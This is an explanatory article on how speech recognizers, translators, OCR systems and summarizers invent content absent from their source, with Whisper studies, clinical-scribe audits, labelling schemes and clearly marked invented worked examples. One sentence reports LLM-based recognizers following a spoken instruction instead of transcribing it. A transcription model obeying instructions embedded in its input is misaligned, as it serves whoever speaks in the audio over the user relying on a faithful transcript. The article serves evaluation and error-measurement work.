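# Invented content in AI transcription, translation, summarization and text recognition

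## How tools that convert speech, text and images come to invent content

Conversion tools transcribe speech, translate, summarize or read scanned pages. Their output should represent the source, which can be a recording, a text or an image. Many current tools use a language model to generate the output piece by piece, and they sometimes write things that the source never contained. Most research papers call this hallucination, but fabrication is a more exact name for output content that the source does not support.

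*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a short recording in which the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The researchers ran it twice through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and both transcripts began with "Take the bread and add butter". The April 2023 transcript continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The May transcript continued with "Take 2 or 3 sticks, dip them both in the mixed egg wash" and an instruction to coat them. "Take" for "pick" is a misrecognition, a wrong reading of something in the source, but the recipe sentences match nothing in the recording. The two recipes differed even though the researchers had left the model's randomness setting at its default of zero.

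Users know these tools can make mistakes but seldom expect them to invent content. They expect a transcript to contain the words people spoke, a translation to keep their meaning, and recognized text to match the characters on the page. A summary may leave things out, but everything in it should come from the document. A tool that only converted its source could not add content that the source lacked, so users who think of the tools this way look for misheard words and for omissions, meaning source content that is missing from the output.

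### Older designs and their ties to the source

Earlier speech recognizers combined separately built parts. An acoustic model scored how well a sequence of words matched the sound, and a language model scored how likely that sequence was as text. For audio X, the recognizer searched for the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(X | W) × P(W)

where the first factor comes from the acoustic model and the second from the language model. As Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, explain, these systems also lined up the frames of the audio, which are slices a fraction of a second long, with the sounds of the words. Knowledge of language was therefore present from the start, and it could turn a mumbled word into a likelier wrong one. But every word in the output had to account for some stretch of the recording.

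Some neural recognizers keep that tie. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network outputs one symbol per frame, either a piece of text or a blank, and its choice at one frame does not depend on its choices at others. A transducer takes its earlier output into account but also steps through the frames and finishes when the audio does. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested one recognizer of each type on about 10,000 recordings, many degraded or accented. They flagged transcripts that diverged sharply from the correct text, mostly by sharing no run of four words with it, and had a language model judge each one. Fluent text on a different subject made up 1 of the 185 flagged CTC transcripts and 8 of the 116 flagged transducer transcripts. The flag missed some cases, and the sampling suggests a total nearer three dozen for the transducer,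 so fluent invention was rare in these designs but not absent. When the researchers deliberately disrupted the networks, none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent fabrication. The badly damaged outputs were loops of repeated words or strings like "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", which readers would recognize as errors.

Translation went through a similar change. Phrase-based systems, the standard before neural networks, assembled a translation from stored phrase pairs and used a language model to favor natural wording. They also kept a record of which source words they had translated. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a four-word sentence. The record starts at 0, 0, 0, 0. A phrase that covers the second and third words changes it to 0, 1, 1, 0, and the translation is complete at 1, 1, 1, 1. Each source word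 is translated exactly once. The neural systems that followed had no such record, and they stopped when they produced an end-of-sentence mark, regardless of which source words they had translated.

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a phrase-based and a neural system on German and English medical text. On more medical text, 1% of the phrase-based system's translations and 2% of the neural system's were readable but wrong in content. On unfamiliar material such as film subtitles and software manuals, the rates were 4% and 35%. The neural system rendered a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as a statement about drug behavior in patients with renal impairment. The phrase-based system also did poorly on the unfamiliar material, where 57% of its translations were inadequate, but most of those also read badly, which gave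 readers some warning. One author judged the translations, using 100 sentences per subject area, and both systems are long out of date, so the lasting result is the difference in how the two designs fail rather than the percentages.

Text recognition also used to work from small units upward. The 2009 version of the open-source program Tesseract first classified character shapes and then applied linguistic processing (Smith, Antonova and Lee, 2009, *Adapting the Tesseract Open Source OCR Engine for Multilingual OCR*). A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text, can instead generate the whole transcription directly from the image. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, attributes much of VLMs' strong performance to their use of linguistic context, but warns that this may become a liability on badly degraded pages.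 It can also alter the text of a legible page. A VLM will often transcribe the misprint "prbolem" as "problem" (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*). This is silent correction, which means changing what the source says into something more regular without marking the change.

Older summarizers often ranked the sentences in a document and copied the top few. The selection could mislead, and a sentence could lose its context, but every sentence came from the original. A generative summarizer writes new sentences, and any of them can contain a claim that isn't in the document.

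### How a decoder writes

The newer designs share a component called the decoder, which writes the output one piece at a time. It works in much the same way whether the source is sound, text or an image.

1. An encoder turns the source into a series of numerical vectors. Whisper does this for 30 seconds of audio at a time.
2. The decoder combines these vectors with the prefix, meaning the text written so far, and assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary. The pieces are words, parts of words and a stop symbol.
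3. The program chooses one piece. It may take the most probable one or draw at random according to the probabilities, and some programs keep several candidate texts going and pick the best at the end.
4. The chosen piece joins the prefix, and the program returns to step 2. The loop ends when the chosen piece is the stop symbol.

For a source X and an output of pieces c₁ to c_L, the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

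P(c₁ | X) × P(c₂ | c₁, X) × … × P(stop | c₁, …, c_L, X)

Every factor depends on the source, and every factor after the first also depends on the prefix. The model uses the source through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece. Training shapes these weights, but nothing in the procedure requires a piece to correspond to any part of the source. Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention-based recognizers did very poorly on long or noisy speech because they had too much freedom in matching sound to text.

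*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, calls the model's decoder "an audio-conditional language model". As a decoder learns to transcribe, it also learns a language prior, an expectation of which words usually follow which, independent of the source. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) describes how to expose this prior by setting the audio input of an attention-based recognizer to zero. The decoder then behaves exactly like an ordinary language model, continuing whatever text it has.

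The prior reflects the training text, including details that no listener could have got from the audio. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper tended to output plausible but almost always wrong speaker names. Many internet transcripts in its training data named the speaker, so the model had learned to supply a name even when the audio gave no clue to it. Further training on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

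### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a decoder has written "Take the bread and add butter." and is choosing among three next pieces: the stop symbol, "In" and "Take". In the training text, a sentence like this is usually followed by another, so the language prior gives stopping a probability of only 10%. In one recording, the speaker clearly stops, and the sound fits the stop symbol 50 times better than it fits either word. In another, the voice trails off into room noise, and the sound fits the stop symbol only twice as well as either word. Multiplying the prior by the fit and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives these probabilities:

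| Next piece | Language prior | Fit, clear audio | Probability, clear audio | Fit, weak audio | Probability, weak audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 10% | 50 | 85% | 2 | 18% |
| "In" | 48% | 1 | 8% | 1 | 44% |
| "Take" | 42% | 1 | 7% | 1 | 38% |

When the audio is clear, the evidence outweighs the prior and the transcript ends where it should. When the audio is weak, the evidence still favors ending there, but the prior outweighs it and the tool begins a new sentence. Once "In" is part of the prefix, "a" becomes likely, and then "large mixing bowl", as each invented word raises the probability of the next. The two possible opening words are also nearly equal in probability, so a little randomness is enough for one run to produce the sentence about the mixing bowl and another the one about the egg wash.

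Treating the prior and the evidence as separate quantities is a simplification, because an actual decoder uses one network to produce a single set of probabilities. Measurements on real models are still consistent with this description. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, examined a small research recognizer built on a language model. For ordinary words, attention moved between text and audio, with audio gaining weight in the deeper layers, but for invented words it stayed almost entirely on text in every layer. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what caused an output, and this was one small model. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the extreme case of clips with no speech and found that three OpenAI versions of Whisper wrote something on every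 one of 1,810 clips, though sometimes only a full stop. Whisper has a symbol for "no speech", but Radford and colleagues found that its probability alone was not enough to identify silent passages.

The bread clip may have produced different results at a randomness setting of zero because the setting did not stay at zero. For long recordings, Radford and colleagues describe a procedure that starts at zero and raises the randomness in steps whenever the average probability of the text is too low or the text is too repetitive. If OpenAI's online service did something similar with short clips in 2023, it would have added randomness just where the evidence was poor.

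Speech recognizers other than Whisper also invent content. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions in five competing companies' services and in early 2024 considered the problem specific to OpenAI. But more recent recognizers use large language models as decoders, and *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) reports output without a basis in the audio from four of them. Some of this output was unsupported repetition. In other cases the recognizer translated the speech or followed a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

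### Why the invented part looks like the rest

The same loop produces fabricated and correct sentences, with the same vocabulary, grammar and punctuation. Translation researchers separate fluency, how natural the output reads, from adequacy, how well it preserves the meaning of the source. A language prior makes output fluent even when the source contributes nothing. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reader can judge fluency from the output alone but must compare the output with the source to judge adequacy.

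The interface doesn't help either, because a vendor can replace a frame-by-frame recognizer with a generative one without changing it. The user still uploads a file and gets text back. The decoder computes a probability for every piece of text it writes, but plain text output omits these numbers. They would be an uncertain guide anyway, since after "In a large mixing", the word "bowl" is highly probable whatever the recording contains. More useful signals may exist inside the model, but a person who sees only the transcript has no access to them. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) showed that the internal state of Whisper's decoder clearly separates speech from other sound, even though the model produces confident transcripts for both.

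### Errors that pass along a chain

Many products perform several conversions in sequence. An AI scribe, which listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, typically has two stages. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes a speech recognizer that transcribes the conversation and labels the speakers, followed by a language model that turns the transcript into a structured note. The language model works mainly from the transcript, so any errors in the transcript become part of its source material.

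In a constructed example, a patient says "I haven't had chest pain", and the recognizer writes "I have had chest pain". The language model turns this into "Patient reports chest pain" and puts it under the heading for symptoms. The note is now wrong about the patient, but checking it against the transcript won't reveal the error because the two agree. The rewriting has also removed the patient's phrasing, which might have made a reader suspicious. *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests scribes under added noise, lists reversed negations and wrong numbers or units among the small transcription errors that can lead to serious ones in the note.

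The second stage can also add errors to an accurate transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found commercial scribes adding physical examinations to notes of telephone consultations, although nobody can perform one by telephone. Finding out where an error entered therefore requires the recording, the transcript and the note. The same applies to a meeting tool that summarizes its own transcript, or a service that reads a scanned letter and then translates it.

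### Word error rate and character error rate

Developers usually report the accuracy of speech recognition as a word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the smallest set of changes that turns the correct transcript into the output. N is the number of words in the correct transcript. The bread clip has six spoken words. The April output has two substitutions ("take" for "pick", "add" for "peanut"), no deletions and nine insertions, so WER = (2 + 0 + 9) / 6 = 183%. Without the recipe sentence, the rate would be 2 / 6, or 33%. WER can exceed 100% because a tool can insert any number of words. The formula gives an invented word the same weight as a misheard one.

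Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. It is common in text recognition and in languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words. Suppose a page prints "prbolem" and the tool returns "problem". If the correct transcript keeps the misprint, two of seven characters differ and the CER is 2 / 7, or 29%. If whoever prepared the transcript corrected the spelling, the CER is zero, and a tool that copied the page exactly gets 29%.

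## Deciding what counts as invented content

Measuring how much a tool invents requires sorting its errors by kind, which word error rate does not do. Reviewers sort errors differently unless they share a rule. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Differing definitions are probably one reason for the wide range.

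### Labelling one claim at a time

The reviewer first splits the output into single claims, meaning statements that can be true or false on their own. "Temperature 38.4°C on examination" contains two, because the value may be right even if no clinician measured it. In a verbatim transcript or a recognized page, where every word matters, the unit is any stretch of text that differs from the source. The reviewer then looks for support anywhere in the source and gives each claim one label:

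- Supported: the source contains the claim, word for word or in a fair paraphrase.
- Misrecognized: the tool misheard or misread a word or number, as with "take" for "pick".
- Silently corrected: the tool tidied up the source unmarked, as with "problem" for "prbolem".
- Inferred: the source does not contain the claim, but a competent reader would draw it from what is there.
- Fabricated: the claim fits none of the other labels.

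Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for clinical notes in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They work for Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software. Their revised automated reviewer checks each claim against every part of the consultation. The first version did not, so it could reject a treatment plan's mention of a penicillin allergy even though the allergy appeared in the patient's history.

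Omissions need a separate list, because finding them means checking the source against the output. Their rate also has a different denominator from the rate of invented content, so the two can't meaningfully be added. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of machine-written notes by fifty doctors. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

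### Contradictions and additions

Researchers commonly divide fabrications into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called Goldsmith's rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because the article mentions Khan but does not support the description. Another system wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source count as neither.

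Additions usually take more work to check than contradictions, because a reviewer can settle most contradictions by finding the relevant passage but has to search the whole source to confirm that an addition isn't there. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a fabrication, and most of the fabrications were additions (extrinsic). The systems tested are now obsolete, so the rate is weak evidence about current tools.

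*When Low CER is Not Enough*, the study of Uruguayan archive documents, uses a different working definition. It counts text as a hallucination if it is linguistically plausible and either lacks direct visual evidence or contradicts the image. This covers contradictions and additions but excludes misreadings, such as when the tool reads an "e" as a "c" on a damaged page. Maynez and colleagues did not need that exception because a summarizer receives the exact characters of its source.

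Requiring invented content to be plausible picks out the errors that readers are most likely to miss. The requirement is less suitable for counting errors, because it excludes meaningless loops of repeated words, which also have no support in the source. It is simpler to label both kinds of error as fabricated and record how convincing each one is as part of its severity.

### Hard cases

Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected the case of a patient whose test result read "null demyelination". An AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage. The error is better labelled fabricated (intrinsic) than omitted, because the resulting text states a diagnosis that the source rules out. It is counted once, with the missing word noted as the cause. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS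 records* instead argues that the tool rendered a real sentence slightly wrong and that no hallucinated fact misled anyone. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but classing the error as an omission would list a false diagnosis among missing details.

In one telephone consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. The note still has a physical examination section describing the rash. The description may be accurate, because the patient could have given it, but the claim that a clinician observed the rash is fabricated. Bahamonde (2026), a physician, makes the related point in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that such errors blur the lines between what someone observed, inferred and verified.

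A search for matching words can miss an invented claim when a speaker mentions something and then takes it back. In another of the audited consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately corrected this to "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note has "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published categories of scribe error, since someone did mention the device. Under the rule above, it is an intrinsic fabrication because the clinician had decided against the splint that the note records as applied.

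Correcting a typing error changes the source text even when it helps the reader. One model in the Uruguayan study corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", although it was told to preserve the spelling. Such a correction is labeled "silently corrected" in any kind of document, though an archivist will count it as an error and someone reading an invoice probably won't. Changing a rare surname into a common one gets the same label, but the consequences can be much worse. On a blurred page, it may be impossible to tell such a change from a misreading, and "misrecognized" is then the more cautious label.

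Translation sometimes requires information that the source lacks. "I am tired" is "estoy cansado" in Spanish if a man is speaking and "estoy cansada" if a woman is, so the translator of an unsigned message usually has to pick one. If nothing in the text indicates the speaker's gender, it makes sense to record the choice separately from errors. The choice isn't forced when the target language has a neutral wording. Turkish, for example, has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". An English translation that uses "he" where "they" would have left the gender open adds information that isn't in the source, which is an extrinsic fabrication.

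Some inferences are uncontroversial. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that gives the number of fugitives in a news story as three, a number that doesn't appear in the story but that a reader can work out from it. Medical inferences are harder to agree on. Vachhani and colleagues accept "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) in the note for a patient who describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, even if the doctor never named the disease. They argue that punishing valid inferences would push developers toward notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. However, they always count a specific drug, dose, test or procedure with no equivalent in the conversation as a hallucination.

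On the other hand, the doctor may have considered an ulcer and rejected it without saying so, and the doctor will be the one signing the note. Vendors also benefit from a lenient rule because it can cut the measured error rate severalfold. Labeling inferences separately lets both sides work from the same review.

An added statement can also be true. The article about the London election did not give the year, yet one system's summary and the BBC journalist's summary both correctly included "2016". Maynez and colleagues consider such additions acceptable if they are correct and improve the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says they could lead to better summaries. But more than 90% of the extrinsic additions in the 2020 study were wrong. The share is probably lower now because current models have more factual knowledge, but a user still can't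 tell a true addition from a false one without looking outside the source. A true addition should therefore still be labeled "fabricated", with a note that it is true.

### How much each kind of output may change

People use a verbatim transcript to find out exactly what someone said, including the slips and false starts. They use a summary to learn the content in less time, so its writer has to select, reword and combine. A label such as "reworded" can therefore mean an error in a transcript but normal work in a summary.

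| Label | Verbatim transcript or recognized page | Translation | Summary or clinical note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Same words | Same meaning | Same facts, reworded or shortened |
| Silently corrected | Error | Usually acceptable if the meaning stays the same | Acceptable if the meaning stays the same |
| Inferred | Error | Acceptable where the target language requires it | Acceptable within limits set in advance |
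| Misrecognized | Error | Error | Error |
| Fabricated | Error | Error | Error |

Reasonable reviewers will disagree mostly about the inferences in the last column. Before anyone sees the output, the organization running the test should write down which inferences it accepts. A hospital might accept "fever" for a temperature of 38.4°C but reject any diagnosis the doctor did not say aloud.

### Choosing the reference

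Each label also depends on the reference, the version of the source that the reviewer checks against. A recording shows whether an AI scribe's note accurately represents the conversation. A careful human transcript is faster to search but may contain mistakes. The patient's medical record can show whether a statement is true, but not whether anyone made it during the consultation.

The tester needs a list of everything the tool received, because the same statement can be supported or invented depending on the input. For example, a note might list a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned but that is in the patient's record. If the scribe had access to the record, the record is part of the source and the claim is supported. Otherwise the allergy is invented, even though it is correct. Similarly, a tool can turn "yesterday" into a calendar date if it was given the date of the consultation,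 but without that information any date it writes is a guess.

Errors in the reference produce false findings. If a human transcriber misses a quiet remark and the tool transcribes it, the tool's correct words look invented. A human-written note or summary is a riskier reference, because its writer may also have added things. *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* (2024) counted medical terms that appeared in generated notes but not in the conversation, and found that even the reference notes contained such terms, partly because their writers used synonyms. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the journalists' summaries often included true information missing from the articles. Fox and colleagues prepared fact sheets for 105 existing consultations and, after an audit, dropped seven.

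A reviewer should therefore check every suspected fabrication against the recording or page image. This removes false findings but does not reveal fabrications hidden by a faulty reference, so the reviewer should also check a sample of the claims that the reference supports.

### Grading severity

The label describes what kind of error occurred, and severity is a separate judgment. Studies often skip it: MEDAI-LLM-SUMM cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risks to patient safety. A usable scale rates consequence and likelihood separately:

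| Grade | Consequence if someone relies on the error | Likelihood that someone will rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Could change treatment, a legal decision or a payment | Reads normally, and no later step is likely to catch it |
| Medium | Misleads a reader or causes extra work | A careful reader or a later check may catch it |
| Low | No practical effect | Obviously wrong |

One note in the scribe audit gave a patient's temperature as 13.7°C when the patient had said 37°C. A false temperature can affect treatment, but hardly anyone would believe this one, whereas the diagnosis left by the missing "null" looks entirely normal. Multiplying the two grades into a single score would hide this difference. The test counts provide a third quantity, how often the tool makes each kind of error.

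Written definitions work better than a general impression of importance. The AI models that reviewed the scribe notes rated only 2 of 44 findings about invented dates as highly important, but 12 were critical under a written clinical rubric. Two clinicians graded 32 findings between them without seeing the rubric's grades. Their grades matched the rubric's exactly on 25 findings and never differed by more than one level.

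### A consultation labelled claim by claim

In this invented example, a doctor telephones a patient and an AI scribe writes the note. The recording is the reference.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | "I'm ringing about your cough. How long have you had it?" |
| 2 | Patient | "Nine days. It's worse at night, and I'm bringing up green stuff." |
| 3 | Doctor | "Any chest pain, or a temperature?" |
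| 4 | Patient | "No pain. My thermometer showed 38.4 last night." |
| 5 | Doctor | "Any allergies or regular medicines?" |
| 6 | Patient | "Penicillin gives me a rash. I take tablets for my prostrate." |
| 7 | Doctor | "I'll send amoxicillin. No, sorry, you're allergic. Doxycycline instead." |
| 8 | Patient | "Right, thank you." |

The note has five sentences: "Five-day history of productive cough, worse at night. Temperature 38.4°C on examination. Takes tablets for prostate. Likely chest infection, amoxicillin and doxycycline prescribed. Advised to call back if breathless."

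| Sentence | Claim | Evidence | Label | Consequence / likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cough has lasted five days | Line 2: "nine" | Misrecognized | Medium / high |
| 1 | The cough is productive | Line 2: "bringing up green stuff" | Supported | |
| 1 | It is worse at night | Line 2 | Supported | |
| 2 | The temperature was 38.4°C | Line 4 | Supported | |
| 2 | A clinician measured it | Line 4: the patient did, at home | Fabricated, intrinsic | High / medium |
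| 3 | The patient takes tablets for the prostate | Line 6: "prostrate" | Silently corrected | Low / low |
| 4 | A chest infection is likely | Lines 2, 4 and 7: symptoms and an antibiotic | Inferred | Depends on the agreed limits |
| 4 | The doctor prescribed amoxicillin | Line 7: the doctor withdrew it | Fabricated, intrinsic | High / medium |
| 4 | The doctor prescribed doxycycline | Line 7 | Supported | |
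| 5 | The doctor advised calling back if breathless | None | Fabricated, extrinsic | Medium / high |

The separate list of omissions contains the penicillin allergy and the absence of chest pain. The allergy is the more serious omission because amoxicillin is a penicillin, so mentioning the allergy would have alerted a reader to the false prescription.

Three of the ten claims are fabricated. A reviewer who does not accept an unspoken diagnosis would report four unsupported claims. If a reviewer relies on a human transcript that omits everything in line 7 after "I'll send amoxicillin," the amoxicillin claim appears supported and the doxycycline claim appears fabricated. The total number of fabricated claims is still three, but the reviewer has approved the dangerous prescription and rejected the correct one.

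## Testing speech transcription

The invented bread recipe comes from the best-known attempt to count fabrications in transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues took nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speakers with and without aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke). They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran every segment through OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May.

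To avoid checking 26,280 transcripts by hand, the researchers first looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the correct transcript. They expected invented text to change between runs and real speech to come out much the same. They then reviewed these segments by hand and confirmed fabrications in 187. The method misses any invention that comes out identically in both runs, so the researchers consider their count too low.

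### Reading the 2023 figures

The study ran Whisper twice on each of 13,140 segments. Whisper invented text in at least one run for 187 segments (1.4%), and 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text. So 125 segments had invented text in both runs and 62 in only one, and a single run would have identified about 156 of the 187 on average.

Of the 312 transcripts, 38% contained at least one kind of content that the researchers list as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false signs of authority such as web addresses in 8%. One speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added "so he killed a number of people". These categories don't measure how likely anyone was to believe the text or act on it.

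Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The researchers suspected that pauses contributed, since 41% of the average aphasia recording had no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the controls. Segments with more silence contained invented text more often, but the difference within each group was small. Among speakers with aphasia, the silent share was 42.4% in segments with invented text and 40.6% in the rest.

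In December 2023, the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced inventions. Chance can't explain the drop, since 125 of the segments had produced inventions twice in the spring. The researchers credit an update to Whisper in late November. They also reran 250 segments drawn at random from the full set and found one new invention. The spring rates are therefore out of date, even for the service that the study tested.

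Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI also transcribed the 187 segments and produced no comparable inventions. This result does not establish a failure rate for those services, because the segments were selected only for Whisper's failures. The other services could easily fail on some of the remaining 12,953 segments. A service that invents text in one segment out of 200, regardless of where Whisper fails, would have a 39% chance of transcribing all 187 without an invention. The result does show that the other services did not share Whisper's failures. A fair comparison needs segments chosen at random, or chosen without reference to any one tool's errors.

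### Whisper in hospitals

Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla said it knew about the hallucinations and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve the notes. But the tool erased the original audio, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so nobody could later check a transcript against the recording.

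The article also gives much higher failure rates than the study, which Schellmann co-wrote. One researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer had found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These are informal counts by people who had run into the problem, and they refer to whole transcripts, which have many more chances to contain invented text than a one-sentence segment.

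### Why silence produces sentences

When a recording contains little or no speech, the decoder's language prior mostly determines the next words. Whisper's training makes this worse, because OpenAI used 680,000 hours of internet audio without checking the transcripts by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that silence, noise or music in such data may be paired with unrelated text, so the model learns to produce text for them.

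The invented phrases suggest that much of Whisper's training text was video subtitles. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the large-v3 version of Whisper on 301,317 clips without speech. "Thank you" made up 25% of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Rarer ones included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from a subtitling website.

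Whisper also works in fixed 30-second windows. It pads shorter clips to that length, and a 34-second recording can leave a second window with only four seconds of sound. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly, averaging 10 seconds, and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. One second of added sound led to detectable inventions in 0.3% of the files, 10 seconds in 11.9%, and 30 seconds in 44.5%. The rate rose noticeably once a file was longer than one window.

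When a window of audio contains no speech, the decoder should stop immediately, but immediate stops are rare in ordinary transcripts. If it writes a phrase instead, that phrase becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next words, which can make it more likely to repeat the phrase and start a loop. The program may also pass the text of one window to the next as context, which can spread a loop across the recording. Zolkepli tested for loops with 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase occurs a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, the faster "turbo" version of Whisper wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as the clip contained. The large-v3 version rarely wrote too many.

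### Tests on audio without speech

Clips without speech make a convenient test because the correct transcript is empty and a reviewer can recognize every invention without listening. Zolkepli's 2026 tests of large-v3 used three kinds of clip:

| Clips | Number | Output contained words | Any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (room tone) | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

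The last two columns differ because some outputs contained only punctuation. The silence figure is rough because each clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may include singing.

Barański and colleagues found words or numbers in only 40.3% of their clips, with the same version of Whisper. Several differences in the set-up help explain the gap:

- They kept Whisper's default settings, which include a filter for silent passages. The filter blanks a passage if the model's "no speech" probability is high and its confidence in the text is low. Zolkepli got no blank outputs at all, which suggests that this filter was off.
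- They removed all music, the category with the highest rate in Zolkepli's tests.
- They set the language to English, while Zolkepli let the model detect it.
- About 84% of their clips came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second clips from YouTube. In a smaller test with sounds cut or joined to different lengths, they found inventions in 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips.

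The settings alone may account for much of it. Zolkepli's "other sounds" come from FSD50K, a public sound library that two other 2026 studies also used to test large-v3. Aparin and colleagues counted a clip as a failure if its scores would get it past Whisper's filter, and got 73.6%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, counted any text left after filtering and got 21.35%. They describe a stricter filter that discards text based on the "no speech" probability alone. They also report exactly 21.35% for a much smaller version of Whisper, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Although each study selected its own clips from the library, the range from 21% to 90% for one model shows that a rate means little without the settings and the counting rule.

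The choice of recordings matters just as much, because a test on recordings cut down to speech can miss most of the failures. Zolkepli searched several collections for two obvious signs of failure: long loops of repeated text, and words where a speech detector found no voice. These appeared in 54.7% of AudioSet clips but only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio whose makers had kept only the spoken parts.

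### Inventions during real speech

Inventions also occur during speech and in other companies' models. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognizers on recordings of earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. Four were versions of Whisper, and three were Nvidia models (Canary, a smaller Canary and Parakeet). From 57,390 segments, the researchers picked those on which the seven transcripts disagreed most. Paid annotators then marked every word or phrase that had no counterpart in the audio.

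The annotators found inventions in 21.4% to 43.8% of the remaining 3,611 segments, depending on the model. Parakeet, at 33.7%, did worse than Whisper large-v3, at 23.8%. The researchers chose these segments for their difficulty, so these aren't rates for ordinary calls. Across all 57,390 segments, the minimum rate for each model is between 1.3% and 2.6%, assuming the other segments contained no inventions. Many inventions were single words such as "you" or "okay", but an AI model used to grade severity rated more than a quarter of each recognizer's inventions as severe distortions of the meaning.

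Word error rate did not separate the transcripts with inventions from the rest. Some with inventions had a rate as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in a sixteen-word segment. GPT-4o mini also worked poorly as an automatic checker. Given the correct text for comparison, it caught 62.6% of the large-v3 transcripts with inventions, but only 30.1% of the transcripts it flagged had any. It is an old model, and newer ones may do better. The annotators, who judged by the recording alone, often found mistakes in the supposedly correct texts, and an arbitrator rechecked and corrected all of those texts.

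### Why a test needs real speech as well

A tool that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on silence. Of the five models in Zolkepli's comparison, a version of Whisper turbo had by far the best results, writing words on only 16.7% of the silent clips and 9.3% of the other sounds. The company Mesolitica had trained it further on Malay speech and on noise clips whose correct transcript was empty.

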